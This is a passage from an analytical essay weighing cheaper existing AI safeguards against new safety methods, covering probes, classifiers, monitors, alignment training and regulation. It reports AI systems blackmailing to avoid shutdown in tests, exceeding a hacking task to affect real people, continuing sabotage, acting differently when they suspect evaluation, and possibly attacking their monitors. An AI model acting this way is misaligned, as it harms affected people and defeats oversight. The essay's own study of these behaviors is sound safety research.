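$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. A harmful passage now produces about the same result no matter how much harmless text surrounds it.

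The team could also have kept the old design and trained it on long inputs, which worked slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive. The new design avoided both the old probe's failure on long inputs and this extra training expense. Like the old probe, it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the text. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini services.

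The repair took some care, because one of the other designs caught every attack in the long inputs but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless ones. The team also knew to test long inputs. If it had tested the standard attention probe only on short inputs, it would have seen the probe miss about 10 percent of attacks and had no reason to expect it to miss 88 percent on long ones.

When an automated attacker disguised the requests, the redesigned probe still missed 42 percent of them, about the same as the standard probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

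The main tests kept the guarded model the same and changed only the inputs. The results are therefore better evidence about new ways of using a model than about a smarter model, and they are no evidence about a model that tries to evade its own monitor.

### Training that carried over and training that did not

Safety training has failed in a similar way. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of tasks at fictional firms and gave them a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. RLHF, the cheapest success in the field, had been enough while people mostly chatted with Claude,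 but it did not fully carry over when Claude began to act as an agent.

The team first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test. The average rate of misbehavior across the blackmail test and two others fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material.

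Training on situations very close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. Anthropic had trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

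A different set of examples carried over much better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so the AI had nothing to gain and took no action. Training on only 3 million tokens of this material, about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples resembling the test, again reduced the rate of misbehavior to about 1 percent. The resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The low rate depended on the quality of the advice. When the team left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19 percent.

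The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model apparently learned something more general than how to pass the blackmail test.

These experiments are encouraging because they suggest that training can carry over, and they show that cheaper training sometimes generalizes better. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker than the best models of December 2026, and the tests used fictional scenarios.

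Other results conflict. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual safety training. Two models with identical safety training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason at length, and did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agents. The two studies used different documents and models, which may explain the disagreement. A regulator considering whether to require this kind of training could not yet assume that it would work on every company's models.

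Greater capability may also make mistakes in training more dangerous. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, explains in an interview that training an aligned model to do one narrow bad thing can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable to this (summarized in Qureshi, 2026).

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was also pessimistic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. That judgment came seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* and concerns newer models, so the methods in that paper had not settled the matter even for the company itself.

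### Models that suspect a test

Developers test whether a method still works on a more capable model, and this gets harder when models recognize tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

This makes good results less informative, though it does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. In an extreme case, a model might always behave well when it suspects a test and misbehave half the time when it does not. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of test cases, testers would see it misbehave in 2 percent of them, but it would misbehave in 50 percent of real tasks where it suspected nothing.

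Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model was deliberately left connected to the internet during the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

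Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. AISI's investigators therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model believed it was in a simulation.

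Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. If two organizations with this much access cannot agree, an ordinary regulator will struggle to judge whether a required method still works.

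This is a problem for Steinhardt's cheaper tests as well as for cheaper safeguards. Even a very cheap test is of little use if the model can detect when it is being tested. The problem matters less for tests of misuse, since a classifier that reads a request for a nerve agent recipe examines the customer's words and has no aims of its own to hide.

### Refitting a method to each new model

Defenders of cheaper methods reply that nobody expects a safeguard to last unchanged. Companies already train a new probe for each new model, and they could redesign the probe when conditions change, as Google DeepMind did. Past work would still be useful, because the team keeps its software, examples and knowledge of what went wrong.

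Safeguards have improved from one generation of models to the next. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a fortyfold increase. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. This shows that refitting safeguards to new models can keep up with human attackers for a while, but the tests did not measure whether it would work against a more capable AI.

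AI may also do more of the refitting. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs automatically, to search for better probes, and AlphaEvolve found one about as good as the team's own redesign. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. They also beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

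These were problems that public tests already measure, on a model that an agent could train for half an hour on a single GPU. Refitting a method requires a way to recognize when it fails. Developers can write unlimited examples of dangerous requests, but they cannot collect confirmed examples of a model successfully hiding its aims. They can deliberately train models to deceive and practice on those, though a model that became deceptive by accident may work differently internally.

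The reply also assumes that developers will notice a failure and survive it. That is reasonable when a probe misses requests about hacking, but much less reasonable when the last safeguard fails on a system that could take control, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

Even so, a cheap method may help address a new danger once it is refitted. Lindsey wants to detect misalignment by inspecting a model's activations, because its written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Probes inspect activations at very low cost. If researchers learn what to look for, companies that already run probes against misuse will have the software they need.

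### Karnofsky's two phases

Karnofsky replies that present methods don't have to work on superintelligent systems. He distinguishes an early phase, in which AI is roughly as capable as people but has different strengths and weaknesses, from a later phase in which it is far more capable. Simple measures may be enough to get useful work out of the early systems, and that work could prepare for the later ones.

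He compares the AI of the first phase to people who would like to rule the world but know they can't. Most of them get on with their lives and obey the law. An AI with somewhat bad aims might likewise do honest research if monitoring made misbehavior unlikely to succeed.

If a company ran a million copies of an AI system at ten times human speed for three months, they would do 2.5 million person-years of work. Karnofsky hopes this work would go toward studying alignment and documenting the risks so well that governments became willing to act. It might also produce ways for rivals to verify one another's promises, and something like antivirus software against dangerous AI.

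Wiblin objected that humanity faces several dangers in succession, including power grabs by people and mistreatment of AI systems, so solving one would leave the others. Karnofsky answered that helpful AI could work on all of them, and that a bad outcome short of catastrophe would leave time to recover. He thinks that if humanity stays reckless, the odds of things going well are about even, which he considers a terrible risk to accept.

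On this view, a cheap monitor is valuable even if it works only in the first phase. Cotton-Barratt's peak complicates this, because he places it just after that phase, among mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. The peak comes partly from the same abundance of AI labor that Karnofsky is counting on. If the million copies are better at capability research than at safety research, or if companies assign them more of it, they will speed up the arrival of the second phase more than the preparation for it. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested made progress on problems with clear scores, which Cotton-Barratt also expects to be the easiest to automate.

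Tests by UK AISI provide some evidence on whether current models would do safety research honestly. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage such research, and both refused to help with it much less often than earlier models. But in tests of whether a model would continue sabotage, Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested.

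The case for cheap methods therefore depends on how long systems stay roughly human-level. If that stage lasts several years, a monitor that every company can afford could protect a great deal of useful research. If it lasts a few weeks, companies would need the monitor in place before it began, and a law would almost certainly come too late unless it had already passed.

### Institutions and habits that outlast the method

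Another reply is that adopting a safeguard changes how a company works. To run a probe, a company has to give a safety team access to its model's activations, decide who responds to an alarm and keep records that investigators can read. These arrangements remain useful after the probe is obsolete. Similarly, a law requiring safeguards would establish a regulator with trained staff and the right to ask questions, which would also remain useful.

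Lindsey's team is an example of an institution that outlasted its method. For years it worked mainly toward a complete understanding of how neural networks operate. Over the past year it has turned to catching misbehavior during training and use, and to investigating incidents, including the one at AISI. Anthropic could redirect the team quickly because the team already existed. Since the incident, AISI has also stopped including internet access as a standard part of its hacking tests.

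How much a company learns depends on what it installs. A firm that downloads a free probe and never looks at the alarms gains little besides the software. Making safeguards cheaper can somewhat work against this learning, because very few people gain experience from a safeguard that runs with almost no staff.

Habits can also be wrong. Staff who have spent three years reviewing alarms about customers may be slow to ask whether the company's own AI agents are a bigger danger. If the budget and job titles all refer to misuse, staff will tend to keep doing the old work.

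### Outdated methods fixed in law

A legislature may take years to change a rule that requires a particular safeguard, even if companies can replace the safeguard itself in a week. From 1940, American rules required cars to have sealed-beam headlights, in which the bulb, mirror and lens formed a single unit. These were cheap and kept out dirt and moisture better than earlier lamps. European carmakers later adopted headlights with replaceable halogen bulbs, which American regulators did not allow until 1983. The old lamps still worked, but an outdated AI safeguard may protect against almost nothing.

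A safety method that has stopped working does more harm if officials and the public go on trusting it. Suppose a law requires a monitor that prevents 10 units of harm a year for three years and then stops working, and the legislature takes another five years to change the law. If nobody relies on the monitor after it fails, the law prevents 30 units of harm. But if officials treat the monitor as proof of safety and approve AI agents that cause an extra 4 units of harm a year over those five years, the net benefit falls to 10 units. If the agents cause an extra 8 units a year, the law causes 10 more units of harm than it prevents.

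A legally required test can give false assurance even before systems become more capable. If a law sets a maximum rate of misbehavior on a particular test, companies have a strong reason to train on situations that resemble it. A model may then pass the test and still misbehave elsewhere, as *Teaching Claude Why* reports of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did almost perfectly on the blackmail test. This can happen without any cheating; Anthropic was trying to fix a real problem.

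State-of-the-art clauses reduce the danger because they do not name a method. But someone still has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and that judgment relies on tests that models increasingly detect as tests. Rules for misuse classifiers are the safest to write this way, because testers can attack a classifier directly and count how many attacks get through.

A legislature could also make each requirement expire after, say, two years unless a regulator renews it. The regulator would need its own testers and access to the newest models, or it would have little basis for refusing to renew a requirement. Firms that sell the required test or audit would also press the regulator to renew, because they would lose business if the requirement lapsed.

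## How to choose between cheaper old methods and new ones

Premise 5 is that a team making known methods cheaper would not do more good by looking for new methods. Nobody has measured the value of either kind of work, but a hypothetical example shows which facts the choice depends on.

### A break-even comparison

All the numbers in this example are made up. A known method cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent wherever developers use it, and the developers who use it now account for 40 percent of the risk. Making it cheaper raises that share to 80 percent. Let $p$ be the chance that the method carries over to the systems that matter most. The expected fall in total risk is

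$$0.10 \times (0.80 - 0.40) \times p = 0.04p$$

or $4p$ points, where a point is 1 percent of the total risk.

The same team could look for a new method instead, with a 5 percent chance of finding one that works on those systems. The new method would cut risk by 50 percent where developers used it, and 40 percent of them would (again weighted by risk). The expected fall is

$$0.05 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.01$$

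or 1 point. The projects are equally good when $4p = 1$, so $p = 0.25$. If the known method has a better than one in four chance of carrying over, the team should make it cheaper.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain from the cheaper known method | Gain from the new method | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4p$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| New method has a 1% chance of success | $4p$ | 0.2 | 0.05 |
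| New method has a 20% chance of success | $4p$ | 4 | 1.00 |
| New method cuts risk by only 25% | $4p$ | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Known method cuts risk by only 5% | $2p$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Lower cost raises use only to 50% | $1p$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lower cost leads to a law, and use reaches 100% | $6p$ | 1 | 0.17 |

The chance of finding a new method is the hardest input to estimate. Well-informed people could defend either 1 percent or 20 percent, and that difference alone moves the break-even point from 0.05 to 1. The effect of price on use matters almost as much. If companies leave out a safeguard for reasons other than cost, as Shlegeris suspects they often do, a lower price may raise its use only to 50 percent, and the cheaper old method can at best tie with a new one.

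The answer can also differ from one danger to another. Developers can refit a misuse classifier to each new model, so $p$ might be 0.7 and the gain 2.8 points. For a monitor that relies on a model writing out its reasoning, $p$ might be 0.1 and the gain 0.4 points. Someone who accepts both guesses should make misuse classifiers cheaper and look for new ways to detect misalignment.

So far the example has left out harm from systems already on sale. If they account for a fifth of the total risk, and the new method arrives too late to help with them, the new method is worth 0.8 points. The cheaper known method is worth 0.8 points on present systems plus $3.2p$ on later ones, so it is worth more unless $p$ is zero. This result depends on finishing the cheaper version while present systems are still in use. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks nearly all the risk comes from superintelligent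 systems.

### Whether new ideas are what is missing

Some researchers think developers could greatly reduce risk by using existing techniques more. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog proposes "putting up bumpers", meaning many largely independent safeguards that catch a misaligned model early enough to correct it. These include inspecting the model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring the model soon after release. The essay predicts that improving and scaling up these tools could remove almost all the risk that developers unknowingly give misaligned agents of about human expert level the chance to do severe harm, "even without further breakthroughs". This prediction does not cover far more capable systems.

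Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that working out what safety work to do is easier than getting it done inside a company with competing priorities. He wants more practical research that companies will use. He also thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, so modest methods look more adequate to him than to Yudkowsky.

Other methods fall somewhere between known and new. Scalable oversight, for example, is a family of techniques that help people supervise AI on work too difficult for them to check unaided. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the basic versions had worked better than he expected, but that less effort had gone into developing them than he had hoped. A researcher who takes up such a method does not have to start with a 5 percent chance of success, and the method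 may still help with systems smarter than people. The invented example has no row for this kind of project, which may be better than either of the two it compares.

### New methods have to become cheap too

A successful new method would start out expensive and awkward to use, as the first Constitutional Classifiers were. In the example, it would cut total risk by 20 points at 40 percent use, and by 40 points if making it cheaper then doubled its use. Making it cheaper is therefore worth 20 points, compared with at most 4 for making the old method cheaper.

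A team that plans to invent a method and then make it cheaper can expect a gain of 2 points instead of 1. It does the second project only if the first succeeds, which happens 5 percent of the time, so the plan takes 1.05 projects on average. The expected gain per project is therefore about 1.9 points, which raises the break-even $p$ from 0.25 to about 0.48.

But the plan depends on somebody knowing how to make the new method cheaper when the time comes. People learn this by working on existing methods. Reflection AI, for example, trained its probe with a technique adapted from Anthropic's. Researchers who worked only on new methods might discover how to detect deception and then need another two years to make the detector practical.

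Inventors can also save some of that time by considering cost from the start. Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, still thinks people developing safety techniques should pay attention to whether the result will be extremely inconvenient or expensive. He found it healthy to spend time thinking from an AI company's point of view, because staff there often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things.

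### Who should pay for cheaper methods

Developers have a strong reason to reduce the running cost of safeguards they already use, so outside work may only replace what they would have done themselves. If there is a 75 percent chance that developers would have made the same saving anyway, an outside team's expected gain in the example falls from $4p$ to $p$ points, and the break-even point rises to 1.

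This incentive is weaker for a company without a classifier, because cheaper classifiers save it nothing. Outsiders who want to help should therefore look for costs that stop companies from adopting safeguards at all, such as the cost of installation.

Like other public goods, a shared tool can be worth building for the industry as a whole but not for any one firm. Suppose a well-maintained safeguard package cost $500,000 to build and saved each of 50 small firms $40,000. The total saving would be $2 million, but no firm would pay more than $40,000 for the package, so none would build it alone. Companies do sometimes supply such tools, as Reflection AI did when it gave away the instructions for installing its probe. But it had already built the probe for its own model, and it has less reason to maintain versions for other companies' models.

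Audit methods have a further problem, which is that the company being audited should not be the one to pay for a stricter audit. METR recently assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

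Repeating that work twice a year at six companies would take about 330 person-weeks, or roughly seven people working full time. Better tools could reduce the labor, but they would not by themselves settle what the public may see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A way to prove such findings without revealing trade secrets would help the public and regulators. A developer would want this method to be cheap but has less reason to want it to reveal much, so a government or a foundation is a more natural funder.

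METR already does some work on the cost of safeguards. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to measure how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with scale. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor model reviewed an agent's actions and flagged cases where the agent was pursuing a second task besides the one it had received. METR compared monitors and agents of different strengths. Such results can help a company find the cheapest monitor that still works and anticipate when agents will become too capable for it.

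Governments also pay for measurement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into both what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Packaging a safeguard so a ten-person firm can install it is closer to ordinary software work, and a public contract may suit it better than a research grant.

It is harder to tell what the AI companies pay for. In the LessWrong discussion *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a commenter pointed out that leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, but many still publish commercially useful safety work. Counting papers would therefore overstate safety's share of their research and make cheaper classifiers look more prominent than safety work with no commercial use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how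 they allocate computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their agents. The figures on computing power would help funders only if they separated work on existing safeguards from work on new ones.

### What automated research changes

AI agents already do a good deal of the engineering in AI research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement.

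If agents take over engineering before they can produce good ideas, people should shift toward producing ideas. A cost reduction that takes a human team two years in 2026 might take agents a week in 2028, so the team would only have achieved it sooner. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), supports this view. People still set the company's research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. OpenAI expected the hardest tasks to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

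A reader of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa gave an example of such a bottleneck. If a team spends half its time on work other than coding and cannot skip any of it, even instant coding can at most double its output. An extra person who helps with that other work is then worth more than another programmer.

But agents still struggle with some engineering. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code is the software that runs a finished model for its users. A probe has to work inside that software without slowing it down, so agents are still weak at work that makes up one of the main costs of cheap safeguards. With overall success rates doubling in seven months, this may soon change.

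The assumption that research ideas will keep coming from humans is also doubtful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments. Each model received a research problem and chose which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out, so a model could not score higher by writing better code. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks with the same coding agent and limits on computing and time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

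Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. They did not test whether a model can decide which problem is worth solving. Their result applies best to work like making a classifier cheaper, where a program can measure both accuracy and cost within hours. A project to find out whether a model is hiding its aims has no such score. On this evidence, agents may take over both the ideas and the engineering in cost reduction, but people still have to decide what counts as success against deception.

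Even that division may not last. When OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

When agents produce more results, people have more to check. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs had formal versions that a computer could check, but most safety results have no such version. A mistaken claim that a monitor catches deception could go unnoticed for much longer, so some researchers choosing between cheaper methods and new ones may do more good by testing what agents produce.

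Faster progress also makes long projects less attractive. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, models would improve during a two-year project by almost as much as they used to in four years. A cheaper method designed for today's models might be obsolete by then, and so might a new method that relies on how today's models work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's estimate favors projects that can deliver something within months. Work on reducing costs often can, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers.

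### Concentrating the cost on the most dangerous tasks

An expensive method may not need to become cheap if developers use it only where mistakes would be catastrophic. If a company gives a fraction $f$ of its tasks a treatment that makes them $k$ times as expensive, its total bill rises by

$$f(k - 1)$$

provided that all tasks cost the same to begin with. Giving 1 percent of tasks a treatment ten times as expensive raises the bill by $0.01 \times 9$, or 9 percent. A treatment a hundred times as expensive on one task in a thousand adds 9.9 percent.

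The extra money could pay for several monitors from different companies, repeated checks by a slower and better-tested model, or an expert who approves each step. Banks let only a few trusted employees move large sums and make everyone else submit a request. An AI company could likewise reserve access to its model's parameters for a small group of heavily monitored agents. This arrangement would suit a new method that works but is far too expensive for ordinary chat.

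Total computing rises more if the dangerous tasks are also the largest. Suppose the dangerous 1 percent of tasks each need five times as much computing as an ordinary task. If an ordinary task takes 1 unit, 100 tasks originally take 104 units, including 5 for the dangerous one. Using ten times as much computing on that task raises the total to 149 units, an increase of 43 percent. AI research could easily fit this description, because it involves long tasks and a misaligned agent could do great damage there.

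Developers also have to know which tasks are dangerous. A treatment that removes 90 percent of the risk from the tasks it covers removes only 45 percent of the total if half the risk is in other tasks. A criminal can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and an agent can cause serious harm during a task that nobody would have ranked among the riskiest 1 percent, as Claude Mythos 5 did during AISI's hacking test. Where danger can arise anywhere, the concentrated approach has to become a cascade, in which a cheap screen checks every task and expensive methods are used only on those it flags. Making known methods cheaper then helps pay for the expensive ones.

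In August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. During the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2 percent.

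The restriction therefore left few computers idle, though OpenAI did not measure how much valuable research it lost. Researchers moved much of the computing to models outside the restriction. This is good if those models are safer, but if a company restricts the wrong models or tasks, the dangerous work may continue elsewhere. A law that focused on a few tasks would also let companies shift work outside its requirements, and some would have a reason to describe their most valuable work as ordinary.

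### Asking companies for larger sacrifices

Researchers can also press companies to accept more of the cost. Shlegeris now favors this more than he did when he wrote *Ten people on the inside*, which proposed research on techniques that work on a low budget. At the expensive end, companies could decide not to train or release a model whose risks they cannot control.

He has promised a fuller explanation, but his post for Redwood Research suggests two reasons. He worries that taking the company's point of view biased him toward looking for the best use of weak influence rather than for ways to cause major changes in how developers handle catastrophically dangerous AI. He also expects outside pressure to lead companies away from the methods that give the most safety for their cost, so improving them does less good.

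A commenter on the post would love to see a set of cheap control techniques that companies could adopt, but fears that AI systems with better hacking skills will attack the monitors themselves and undo many of the gains. This would lower $p$ in the break-even example.

Larger sacrifices looked less far-fetched by late 2026. After the Hugging Face incident that summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its chief scientist then called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Amodei has also called for slower development at the frontier. These statements are weaker evidence than the pause, because an executive can more easily endorse a general slowdown than accept one that applies only to his own company.

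Technical staff have the inside influence that Shlegeris described, so they are well placed to ask for such sacrifices. They can also produce evidence of danger, which may persuade a developer that shares their values but thinks the risk is low. Both tasks take time that they could otherwise spend making known methods cheaper or inventing new ones.

A company's willingness to pause also depends partly on the existing safety methods that researchers could improve instead of developing new ones. During its pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring, and it resumed some work under the new controls while other work stayed suspended. A company that knows it can install good monitoring within two weeks may agree to stop more readily than one that expects to wait a year, though it will also start again sooner.
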